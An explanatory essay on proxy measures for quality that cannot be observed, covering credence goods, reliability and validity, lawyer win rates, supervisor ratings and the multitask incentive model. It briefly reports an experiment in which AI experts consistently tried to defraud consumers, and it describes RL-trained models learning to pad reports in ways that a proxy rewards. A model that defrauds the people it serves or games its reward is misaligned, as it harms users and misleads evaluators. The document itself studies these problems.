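# Proxy metrics for unobservable quality in evaluating AI outputs and professional work

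## What a proxy for quality is and why one is needed

A proxy for quality is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a quality they cannot observe, or can observe only late or at great expense. For example, a school might judge teaching by test scores, a client might judge a lawyer's advice by how many cases the lawyer has won, and a company might judge whether its AI model's answers are sound by how often people prefer them to a rival's. Each measure is useful only to the extent that it correlates with the quality it replaces.

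From here on, quality (Q) means what the evaluator cares about, and the proxy (M, for measure) means what they count instead. Three proxies are common in professional work and in AI. A win rate is the share of contests won, such as court cases or side-by-side comparisons of two answers. A benchmark score is typically the share of a fixed set of test tasks that an AI model gets right. An output count is the number of finished pieces of work, such as papers published or cases closed.

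### Why quality is hard to see

The quality of some work becomes clear only with time. On the day of the operation, a hip replacement that will fail in eight years looks the same as one that will last. Other work can be judged immediately, but only by another expert. Sometimes nobody can judge the work even after it has served its purpose, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

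Economists classify qualities by when and how a buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished "search qualities", which a buyer can determine by inspection before the purchase, from "experience qualities", which the buyer can determine only afterwards. His examples in *Advertising as Information* are the style of a dress for the first and the taste of a brand of canned tuna for the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are worth having but which the buyer can judge only by paying for further information, not through normal use. Their example, quoted in *Contesting Fake News* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023), is the removal of an appendix, which was right or wrong depending on whether the organ was diseased.

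One service can have qualities of all three kinds. Before an operation, a patient can compare surgeons' qualifications and waiting times. Afterwards, the patient knows whether the pain has gone. Whether the operation was necessary is a credence quality, because the patient can't tell from feeling well. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that a patient does just as well after losing a healthy appendix as after losing a diseased one.

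Sellers can exploit buyers who cannot check quality. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This is consistent with surgeons operating more freely on patients who cannot judge whether they need surgery, though doctors' families may also differ in health or in their willingness to have surgery. The article also shows how a check can replace one kind of cheating with another. Suppose a car owner pays only if the car runs after the repair. The mechanic then has to fix the car, but can do a small repair and bill for a large one. If the owner also asks to see the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for work that wasn't done, but can still profit by replacing parts that were fine.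 The working car and the old parts are both proxies for the right repair at the right price, and a dishonest mechanic can provide both while doing unnecessary work.

A research report written by an AI system has the same structure. The reader can see its length, layout and list of sources before relying on it, and some of the consequences of its advice after acting on it. Even then, a reader outside the field cannot tell whether the report left out a study that overturns its conclusion, so this is a credence quality for that reader. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write expert reports, addresses the concern that non-specialists and AI models acting as graders may miss subtle errors and omissions that a specialist would catch. It gives the grader a list, for each task, of what an expert would expect to find. *RubricAtlas* (2026) has a judge model (an AI model that grades or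 compares outputs) look for ten kinds of flaw without access to the web. A judge can often detect from the text alone that a conclusion goes beyond its support, but it may need outside knowledge to detect that a cited source does not contain the claim.

AI models can also be the experts whom the customer has to trust. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran experimental markets in which only the expert learned whether a consumer's problem was big or small. When no rule required experts to solve the problem, human consumers were mostly less willing to approach an AI expert than a human one. Their caution had some basis, because in markets where AI models played both sides, the AI experts consistently tried to defraud the consumer, though less so when Erlei gave them objectives that included concern for others.

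### Discrepancy, reliability and validity

The rest of the vocabulary is easiest to learn from an invented example in which the true quality is given. Five analysts write research reports. Each analyst's quality is the mark, out of 100, that specialists would give the reports after weeks of re-checking every claim. No employer could afford that, so a clerk scores the reports on a checklist that covers the number of sources, a summary at the top, charts and clean formatting. The last two columns show what happens once pay depends on the checklist.

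| Analyst | Quality (Q) | Score (M) | Discrepancy (M − Q) | Quality when M sets pay | Score when M sets pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes | 80 | 74 | −6 | 78 | 78 |
| Boris | 70 | 78 | +8 | 66 | 84 |
| Clara | 60 | 57 | −3 | 48 | 88 |
| Denis | 50 | 53 | +3 | 36 | 90 |
| Edith | 40 | 38 | −2 | 37 | 70 |
| Average | 60 | 60 | 0 | 53 | 82 |

The discrepancy is the proxy minus the quality, M − Q, when both are on the same scale. The checklist overstates Boris's quality by 8 points and understates Agnes's by 6.

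Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than chance. We estimate it by measuring twice. Suppose a second clerk applies the same checklist to comparable reports by the five analysts and gives scores of 71, 75, 62, 49 and 43. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.97, where 1 means a perfect rising straight-line relation and 0 means no straight-line relation. Roughly 97% of the variation therefore reflects real differences, and the rest is due to chance.

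But a measure can pick up real differences that are not differences in quality. Boris scores higher than Agnes on both occasions, although her work is better, because he writes tidy reports with long source lists and the checklist counts those features. Validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the quality it is meant to reflect. In the table, we can measure it as the correlation between M and Q, which is 0.94. Outside an invented table, nobody has the Q column, so validity is much harder to establish than reliability. A word count is almost perfectly reliable, since every recount gives the same number, but it may be unrelated to whether a report is right.

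*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on AI models as judges, also distinguishes random from systematic measurement errors. Averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that benchmarks matter only as estimates of a model's capabilities, and that many flawed benchmarks together should give a better estimate than one. That holds when their flaws are independent. Ten checklists that all count sources would put Boris ahead ten times, which is presumably why the paper calls for formal measurement models in addition to plain averaging.

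People who build AI benchmarks have often skipped both checks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The paper divides each benchmark into three parts: an ability, a task that stands for it, and a way of scoring the task. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is grade-school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that match exactly. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the task and score reflected the ability, and the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as authors suggesting that their design better captured what users want. When comparing results, 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Practice may have improved since 2024.

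### Describing, selecting and rewarding

Whether the checklist is a good proxy depends on how the employer uses it. Specialists in educational testing have long held a similar view about tests. In *Evaluating test validity*, Shepard (2016) defends the definition in her profession's official standards, which ties validity to the proposed use of a score. She cites a line from 1946: "we cannot label a test valid or not valid except for some purpose." For proxies of quality, three purposes need to be distinguished.

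The first use is to describe quality. The employer wants to know how good the reports are overall, or whether this year's are better than last year's, and nobody reacts to the score. The checklist works well for this. Its average is exactly right because the discrepancies cancel out, and it puts the five analysts in nearly the right order. Even a constant error would have little effect on a comparison between years.

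Selecting means picking the best scorers, for a promotion or a contract. A good overall correlation is no longer enough, because only the order near the cut-off matters. The checklist identifies the right two people to promote, but an employer with only one promotion to give would wrongly choose Boris over Agnes. In general, high scorers tend to be people whom the measure overrates, a problem that comes under Goodhart's law. Selection also requires evidence that the measure suits the particular decision. In Griggs v. Duke Power Co (1971), which Shepard recounts, the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for better jobs. The tests may have measured intelligence well, but they had a discriminatory effect on Black applicants, and the company had no evidence that they were related to job performance.

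A score is rewarded when people know that pay, standing or survival depends on it. Whether rewarding M improves Q depends on whether the actions that raise M also raise Q, which the correlation of 0.94 does not show. The last two columns of the table show how badly rewarding M can turn out. The analysts can raise their scores in minutes by adding sources, whereas checking sources takes days and does not raise the score, so they move their hours from checking to adding. Economists analyse this shift with the multitask model. Agnes barely changes her habits, but Denis changes his completely and ends with the highest score and the worst reports. The average score rises from 60 to 82, so an employer who sees only the scores would think the bonus scheme a great success, but average quality falls from 60 to 53 and the correlation between the two drops from 0.94 to about −0.08.

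The bonus might have improved the reports if the checklist had included an item that only real checking could satisfy, such as a passage from each source that supports the claim. But we cannot tell the two checklists apart using data from before the bonus, since both could correlate with quality equally well when nobody was trying to score well. Shepard makes a related objection to a rival definition of validity, under which a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. She argues that an intelligence test can meet this definition and still be affected by how much practice people have had on similar questions.

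### Training a model on a reward

Developers use selection and reward with AI models too. They may generate twenty answers and select the one with the highest score, or train the model with the score as its reward.

A language model is a huge collection of numbers that together determine how likely it is to produce any given piece of text. In reinforcement learning, a kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, and a program, a person or a judge model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats many times. Quality affects this process only through the reward. If reports with long source lists score well, the model becomes more likely to produce long source lists, whether or not the sources support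 anything, and it does so without any intention to cheat.

How much damage this does depends on how closely the reward follows quality. A proof-checking program can confirm every step of a mathematical proof. Software can be rewarded for passing its tests, which is a weaker guarantee but still a direct check on what the code does. A research report has no equivalent check, so the reward has to come from a person's or a judge model's impression of it.

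That difference now shapes what AI models are good at. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers outright. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has found something similar. When it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another METR test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI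 research are also getting harder to measure.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, thinks people draw the wrong lesson from results like these, because AI can be worse at some tasks and still be improving at them. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He also argues that ease of checking is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks, only more slowly. He may well be right about the trend, and the METR results do not contradict him, since they measure how well AI performs and not how fast it is improving. But his first piece of evidence is a benchmark of over a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. How much we can conclude from a rising score depends on how well the benchmark tracks good reasoning and whether developers have begun to train for it.

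## What a win rate or rating reveals about a professional

Win rates can mislead a client choosing between lawyers, even if no lawyer tries to inflate them. A win rate depends on luck, on the kinds of case the lawyer takes, and on which of those cases settle before a verdict. A lawyer could also inflate it by turning away weak cases, as surgeons may turn away risky patients once their results are public.

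### Luck

Suppose that each lawyer has a true win probability, the share of cases they would win over an endless run of similar ones, and that these probabilities average 50% across the profession. If the standard deviation is 5 points, about two-thirds of lawyers fall between 45% and 55%. A client sees only a limited number of results, and a lawyer whose true probability is 50% will often win as few as 45 or as many as 55 cases out of 100 by luck alone.

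If we measure variation by the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the reliability of the win rate is:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + chance variance)

For a lawyer with win probability p and n cases, the chance variance in the win rate is p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.5 and n = 100, that is 0.0025, or a standard deviation of 5 points. The true variance between lawyers is also 0.05² = 0.0025, so the reliability is 0.5. With 25 cases, the chance variance is four times as large and the reliability falls to 0.2.

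The best estimate of a lawyer's true win probability follows directly:

best estimate = average + reliability × (observed win rate − average)

If a lawyer won 60 cases out of 100, the best estimate of their true win rate is therefore 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 55%. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage towards the mean. They make it because 60 wins could come from a 60% lawyer with ordinary luck or a 55% lawyer with good luck. Only about 2% of lawyers have a true win rate of 60% or more, and far more are near 55%, so some good luck is the likelier explanation. Likewise, a lawyer who won only 40 cases is probably better than that, and the best estimate is 45%.

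| Cases | Standard deviation due to chance | Reliability | Best estimate after winning 60% | Probability that this lawyer is above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 0.2 | 52% | 67% |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.5 | 55% | 92% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 0.8 | 58% | over 99% |

Nobody knows the true variance in advance, but we can estimate it by subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance. If lawyers with 100 cases each have win rates with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, the observed variance is 0.005. Chance accounts for 0.0025 of that, which leaves 0.0025 for real differences. The estimate is rough when there are few lawyers. The choice of which average to shrink towards also matters, since a patent specialist's win rate should move towards the average for patent specialists rather than the average for all lawyers.

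Surgeons' results can be much less reliable than the lawyers' in this example. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, a review, describes a study by Quinn and colleagues of 2,724 physicians at 51 Illinois hospitals. In 30 months of data on seven outcomes, the median reliability for an individual surgeon was 0.1. With a reliability of 0.1, the best estimate for a surgeon is only a tenth of the way from the average to the surgeon's own record.

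Deaths are even harder to use because they are rare. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* pooled 21 studies and found an average death rate of 3.1%, or one or two deaths in 50 operations. By one of its calculations, if a test wrongly flags only one ordinary surgeon in a thousand, a surgeon who does 50 operations a year would need a death rate more than five times the average to stand out. England's National Health Service nevertheless began publishing individual surgeons' death rates in June 2013. According to *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, a study at the time warned that this could lead to false complacency. A surgeon's record may look normal only because there are too few operations to show a problem.

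### Case mix and risk adjustment

More cases reduce the effect of luck on a win rate, but they don't correct for differences in difficulty. The example below compares two lawyers and treats their win rates as true probabilities, so luck plays no part.

| Lawyer | Easy cases won | Hard cases won | All cases won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 of 80 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |
| B | 17 of 20 (85%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 53 of 100 (53%) |

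B is 5 points better at both easy and hard cases, yet looks 19 points worse overall because most of B's cases are hard. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

Risk adjustment tries to remove the effect of difficulty. One method applies each lawyer's win rates to the same mix of cases. If half the cases were easy and half hard, A would win 60% and B 65%. Another method compares each lawyer's wins with the number an average lawyer would have won with the same cases. Together, the two lawyers won 81% of easy cases and 44% of hard ones. At those rates, A would have won 73.6 cases and B 51.4, so A won 1.6 fewer than expected and B 1.6 more. The gap is smaller than under the first method because A handled most of the easy cases and B most of the hard ones, so each lawyer is compared largely with their own results. A benchmark drawn from many other lawyers would avoid this. With real data, the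 expected figure usually comes from a statistical model that uses whatever the records contain about each case.

Mojon, Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Data-Driven Law Firm Rankings to Reduce Information Asymmetry in Legal Disputes*, applied this idea to 60,540 civil lawsuits in US federal courts. A raw win rate would have favoured firms that defend, since defendants won 70% of contract cases and 86% of civil rights cases. Mojon and colleagues started from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score and makes the probability of winning depend on the difference between two scores. They added an advantage for the defendant, which varies with the type of case:

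probability that the defendant's firm is the favourite = 1 / (1 + e^−(D + a − P))

Here D and P are the scores of the defendant's and the plaintiff's firms, and a is the defendant's advantage. Another term accounts for the chance that the favourite loses through luck. The method also starts from an assumed spread of scores, which, for firms with few cases, has an effect similar to shrinkage.

The resulting scores had almost no correlation with well-known rankings based on reputation and size. Mojon and colleagues tested the scores on later cases, rebalanced so that each side won half. The scores predicted the winner almost 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and less than 53% for the best reputation ranking. So a firm's past results contain a modest amount of information that its prestige does not.

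The tort cases show how hard it is to separate a firm's strength from the strength of its cases. Defendants won 85% of them, but the fitted advantage of 0.32 implies that a defendant would win only about 58% if the two firms were equally strong. Under the model, most of the imbalance comes from defendants having better firms. That may be true, but if many tort firms work only for plaintiffs, the data give little basis for distinguishing weak firms from firms whose clients have weak claims.

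Risk adjustment also cannot account for difficulty that nobody recorded. Some cases recorded as "hard" are harder than others, and if clients with the hardest ones seek out the best lawyers, those lawyers will look worse than they are even after adjustment. Mojon and colleagues think this is uncommon, because few clients know enough to match lawyers to cases and companies tend to stay with the firms they already use, but they concede that evidence of this is difficult to gather.

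Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) found that knowing which law firms were involved added little to forecasts of a case once the forecaster had the case record and the outcomes of comparable cases. As the paper warns, this does not show that lawyers hardly matter. A good lawyer writes better pleadings, which become part of the record, so adjusting for the strength of the pleadings removes some of the skill the comparison is supposed to measure.

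### Cases that settle

All these methods need cases with recorded results, but many disputes end in private settlements. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) argued that the disputes that reach trial are not representative of all disputes, and that under certain conditions plaintiffs will win about half of them, whatever the legal standard.

Their argument begins with the decision to settle. Suppose a plaintiff would win $100,000 at trial, and a trial would cost each side $10,000 more than a settlement. The plaintiff thinks the chance of winning is 50%, so will accept anything above $40,000. The defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16% and will pay at most $26,000. No offer suits both, so they go to trial. In general, a trial happens when

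plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > extra cost of trial to both sides / amount at stake

Both estimates are of the plaintiff's chance of winning. In this example they must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

In Priest and Klein's model, such large disagreements arise mainly in close cases. The facts of each case lie somewhere on a line, and the legal standard is a point on that line. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of the standard and loses every case on the other. Each party estimates where its case lies, with some error. Klerman and Lee (2025) work through the effect of these errors in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. If one party's estimate is exactly at the standard and the other's is one standard deviation of error away, their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by 34 percentage points. If both estimates are well to the same side of the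 standard, the same gap between them changes that chance by only about 2 points. Parties to a lopsided case therefore agree about who would win, and settle. The cases left for trial cluster around the standard, with roughly as many on one side as on the other.

If the model is right, a lawyer's win rate at trial may be a poor measure of what the lawyer achieves for clients. A lawyer with 100 clients, 60 of whom have strong claims, might settle those 60 for nearly their full value and win half of the other 40 at trial, for a win rate of 50%. A colleague with identical clients might negotiate badly and have to take all 100 claims to trial. If he won 54 of the strong claims and 20 of the others, his win rate would be 74%, but his clients would have paid for 60 extra trials and lost six claims that the first lawyer would have settled.

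The prediction of 50% requires strong assumptions. Both sides must be very good at estimating the merits, have the same amount at stake, and settle whenever some amount would suit both. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that, under the model's assumptions, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% as the parties' errors approach zero, for a wide range of underlying disputes. But as the errors approach zero, so does the number of trials. Priest and Klein thought that real courts were close to this limit because they put the US settlement rate at 99%. But judges dispose of many cases without a trial or a settlement, and Klerman and Lee give a better estimate of about two-thirds. In other countries the settlement rate is often 20% or lower.

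Other models of settlement do not predict a 50% win rate for plaintiffs. When the defendant knows the merits of the case and the plaintiff does not, defendants who expect to lose are more willing to settle, so those who go to trial tend to win. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that any win rate for plaintiffs is possible in a model of this kind.

The evidence supports the general claim about selection much better than it supports the figure of 50%. In the most direct test that Klerman and Lee describe, Studdert and Mello had experts review the files of medical malpractice claims, including settled ones. Trials resolved 10% of the claims that involved a medical error and 23% of those that did not, so verdicts came disproportionately from weak claims. Klerman found the opposite pattern in thirteenth-century private prosecutions, where judges for a time took jury verdicts even in cases that the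 parties had settled. Juries found the defendants guilty in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones. A study of New York City cases that compared settlement amounts with the expected value of trial awards found little or no selection.

Most studies find that plaintiffs' win rates at trial differ from 50%, though few of these studies meet the model's conditions. Waldfogel (1995), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, tested the model more carefully by comparing win rates with trial rates. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where only about a tenth of cases went to trial and, as the model predicts, win rates varied widely where trials were common. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, found that the model fitted four of six types of case.

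Priest and Klein went too far when they also concluded that win rates at trial reveal nothing about the law or the quality of claims. Siegelman and Donohue reasoned that weaker employment discrimination claims reach court during recessions, when people who lose their jobs have more reason to sue. If settlement filtered out every difference in quality, plaintiffs would have won as often in recessions as at other times, but they won less often. For the same reason, a lawyer's trial record probably carries some information about how good the lawyer is, but a client would learn more by also seeing the settlements.

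### Supervisors' ratings

An employer can often ask a supervisor who has watched the work to rate it. The supervisor may know that a case was hopeless or that a settlement was excellent, and can take that into account. But supervisors differ in what they notice and how strict they are, so a rating depends partly on who gives it.

*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) combined earlier studies in which two supervisors rated the same employees, and found an average correlation of 0.52 between their ratings of overall performance. If we treat every disagreement as random error, this correlation is the reliability of one supervisor's rating, and the rating is about as reliable as a win rate from 100 cases in the earlier example. Averaging helps here too. *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Shen, Cucina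 and colleagues, 2014) calculates a reliability of 0.68 for the average of two supervisors' ratings and 0.76 for the average of three.

Later estimates are higher. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argued that earlier work had included comparisons between an employee's direct supervisor and more senior managers. In 22 samples where both raters directly supervised the employee, the average correlation was 0.65. It was 0.67 for ratings collected by researchers and 0.60 for ratings made as part of the organisation's normal operations. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, also found an average of 0.65 across 132 samples, using a method that keeps very large studies from dominating the result. They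 found 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees, and recommend using a figure for the particular job rather than an overall average.

The exact reliability of the ratings matters because psychologists use it to adjust other results. Random error in ratings weakens their correlation with anything else, such as a hiring test. To estimate how well the test would predict performance measured without error, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so a lower reliability makes the test appear better. For tests of general mental ability, Shen and colleagues give an observed correlation of 0.37. With a reliability of 0.52, the adjusted correlation is 0.51, whereas a reliability of 0.65 would give 0.46 and one of 0.80 would give 0.41.

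LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014) objected to this in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, arguing that much of the apparent improvement in predicting job performance came from researchers accepting very unreliable ratings and then making large corrections, and that the results look implausible when several hiring tests are combined. Shen and colleagues replied that 0.52 agreed with other estimates, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.60, and that dividing every correlation by the same number does not change which test comes out best. The second point helps an employer choose between tests, but not decide whether any of them is worth its cost.

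Murphy and DeShon (2000) raised a more basic objection in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, arguing that supervisors disagree for systematic reasons rather than through random error. For example, one supervisor may see an employee with clients while another sees only the paperwork, and both may be right. The correlation between their ratings then understates how much real information the ratings contain. It can also overstate it, such as when both supervisors are impressed by confident people. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000) replied in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability* that correlations between raters do indicate reliability. They added that Murphy and DeShon's reasoning would rule out the standard measurement models for job ratings and other measures.

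This disagreement is partly about what the employer wants to know. If performance means what any suitable supervisor would recognise, then a view held by only one supervisor counts as error, and the correlation between supervisors is the right figure. Shen and colleagues defend this position because a company hires people for its own benefit, not for a particular boss's. But if each supervisor sees a different and important part of the job, treating their differences as error discards useful information.

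These corrections estimate a relationship across a whole group, so they don't make any individual's rating more accurate. To judge one employee, the employer should shrink the rating toward the average, as with a win rate. If the rating's reliability is 0.52, someone rated 10 points above average is best estimated at about 5 points above.

Supervisors can agree with each other and still be wrong, so researchers have also compared ratings with objective output, such as sales. *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (Bommer and colleagues, 1995) combined such studies and found an average correlation of 0.39 after correction, which means the two measures share only about 15% of their variance. Part of the mismatch may come from the objective measures. A salesperson's total also depends on the territory, much as a lawyer's win rate depends on the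 cases, and it leaves out help given to colleagues.

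## How paying for a measured task shifts effort away from an unmeasured one

Salespeople may help their colleagues less once their employer starts paying them by their sales totals. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed the multitask model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of output.

Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both effects can happen at once, and the model shows when the extra effort is worth the loss of untested teaching.

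### A bonus for one of two tasks

Suppose a teacher puts effort e1 into skills that a test covers and effort e2 into skills that it does not. The school cannot observe either. It sees only the test result, which is e1 plus chance, and it pays

pay = fixed wage + b1 × test result

where b1 is the bonus per unit of measured performance. The school gains B(e1, e2) from the teaching. The teacher bears a cost C(e1, e2) in time and fatigue, less any enjoyment. The teacher also dislikes risk, and a bonus makes income depend partly on luck. If s1² is the variance of the chance part of the result and r is the teacher's degree of risk aversion, this uncertainty is as bad for the teacher as losing r·b1²·s1²/2 in pay. The best bonus maximises what is left for the two sides together:

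net value = B − C − r·b1²·s1²/2

Pay itself drops out, because it only moves money from the school to the teacher.

B1 and B2 are the school's gains from one more unit of effort on task 1 and task 2. C11 is how quickly the cost of the next unit of effort on task 1 rises as the teacher does more of that task, and C22 is the same for task 2. C12 is how much a unit of effort on one task adds to the cost of the next unit on the other. If C12 is positive, the tasks are substitutes, as when an hour of drilling leaves less energy for discussion. If it is negative, they are complements, as when preparing one lesson makes the other easier to teach.

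The teacher adds effort to task 1 until the next unit costs b1. On task 2, which earns no bonus, the teacher stops when the next unit would no longer be enjoyable. Now suppose a larger bonus adds one unit to e1. The next unit of task 2 then costs C12 more than before, so the teacher cuts e2 by C12/C22. The school gains B1 from the extra unit of task 1 but loses B2·C12/C22 on task 2. Weighing the net gain against the costs of effort and risk gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

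b1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s1²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

The numerator is the school's net gain from the extra unit. The denominator lowers the bonus when the teacher is more risk-averse, when the test is noisier, or when effort is harder to shift.

If B1, B2, C11, C22, r and s1² all equal 1, the best bonus is 0.5 for unrelated tasks (C12 = 0). It falls to 0.29 for substitutes with C12 = 0.5 and rises to 0.86 for complements with C12 = −0.5. The best bonus for the same test is therefore three times as large for these complements as for these substitutes.

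A more accurate test solves only part of the problem. Removing all the noise raises the best bonus for the substitutes from 0.29 to 0.5, which is only half of what task 1 is worth. With the original noise, if task 2 were worth three times as much as task 1, the formula would give a bonus of −0.29, so the school would want to pay for worse test results. Teachers could easily produce worse results, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when people can lower their measured performance without effort, the best bonus may be zero.

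The table below shows how much effort a teacher puts into each task at different bonuses when the tasks are substitutes. It uses the cost function C = e1²/2 + e2²/2 + e1·e2/2 − e1 − e2, in which the last two terms represent enjoyment.

| Bonus | Effort on tested skills | Effort on untested skills | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 2.10 |
| 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 2.00 |
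| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.50 |

A school that cared only about test results would choose a bonus of 0.57. Results would more than double, but the school and the teacher together would be no better off than with no bonus. At a bonus of 1, results would triple, the untested teaching would stop, and net value would fall by a quarter.

The model's treatment of risk has weaker support. According to *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), the standard test is whether firms use less incentive pay in more uncertain environments, and studies have not reliably found that they do. The shift of effort between tasks does not depend on the treatment of risk, because it comes from the numerator.

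### Fixed wages and separate jobs

The best bonus for task 1 can fall to zero if the two tasks draw on the same attention, so that the strain on the teacher depends only on total effort. An hour is then equally tiring on either task, and any bonus for task 1 leads the teacher to spend every hour on it. The school would have to reward both tasks equally to get both done, and since it cannot reward task 2, it should not reward task 1 either.

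Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a builder who remodels a home. The homeowner can tell whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless when the builder neglects these entirely, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This may be why such bonuses are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction, where buyers can better specify and monitor quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention another possible reason: homeowners often change the design partway through, which voids any deadline.

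The proof relies on the builder doing some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, and that within that range they will divide their time as the employer asks. If the builder did nothing for a fixed wage, the employer would have to choose between paying a bonus that distorts the work and getting no work at all.

Fast-food chains offer some evidence. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, companies such as McDonald's owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales, so they had a strong incentive to sell, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the model, this difference comes from ownership. Franchisees lose money if they let the restaurant run down, but a manager with a sales bonus might neglect it. Other differences between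 owners and employees could produce the same pattern.

Employers can also redesign the job. If one teacher handles basic skills and another handles creative thinking, the school can give the first a large bonus without drawing effort away from creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that even when two workers are identical, it is best to give one all the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other all those that are hardest to measure. The first worker can then be given stronger incentives and works harder. But many tasks can't be divided this way. A factory can't assign speed to one welder and care to another when both go into the same weld. Another option is to forbid competing activities, such as selling another company's products during working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that many bureaucratic rules are a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure.

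Another approach is to hire people who already care about the neglected task. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argue that firms should choose managers who favour the goals the firm measures badly, and tie their pay strongly to the goals it measures well. This could explain why companies with environmental and social commitments hire chief executives who share them, yet tie little of the executives' pay to those commitments. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, reach a similar conclusion about profit and social impact. However, candidates can pretend to care about the neglected task to get the job.

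### The angle between a proxy and quality

So far, each task has been either measured or unmeasured, but most proxies capture some tasks better than others. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the proxy and those that raise quality. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie in 1994, and George Baker in several articles, developed a way to treat distortion as an angle.

The worker chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks, e = (e1, e2). The list f = (f1, f2) gives how much a unit of each effort adds to quality, and g = (g1, g2) gives how much it adds to the proxy. Quality is then f·e = f1·e1 + f2·e2, and the proxy is g·e. We measure effort relative to what the worker would do without a bonus, so a negative number means doing less than that. The cost of effort is (e1² + e2²)/2, and the worker doesn't mind risk.

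For a bonus b, the worker maximises b(g·e) minus the cost of effort, and so chooses e = b·g. The size of the bonus determines how much the worker does, but the proxy alone determines the mix. Net value is b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2, where |g| is the length of g. The best bonus is therefore f·g/|g|², which yields a net value of (f·g)²/(2|g|²). Under the ideal plan, the worker would choose e = f, for a net value of |f|²/2. Dividing one by the other gives

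share of ideal net value = (f·g)² / (|f|²·|g|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. The economist Budde credits this result to Baker. If both tasks are equally valuable, so that f = (1, 1), four proxies compare as follows.

| Proxy (g) | Best bonus | Efforts | Share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 100% |
| (1, 0.5) | 1.2 | (1.2, 0.6) | 90% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 50% |
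| (1, −0.5) | 0.4 | (0.4, −0.2) | 10% |

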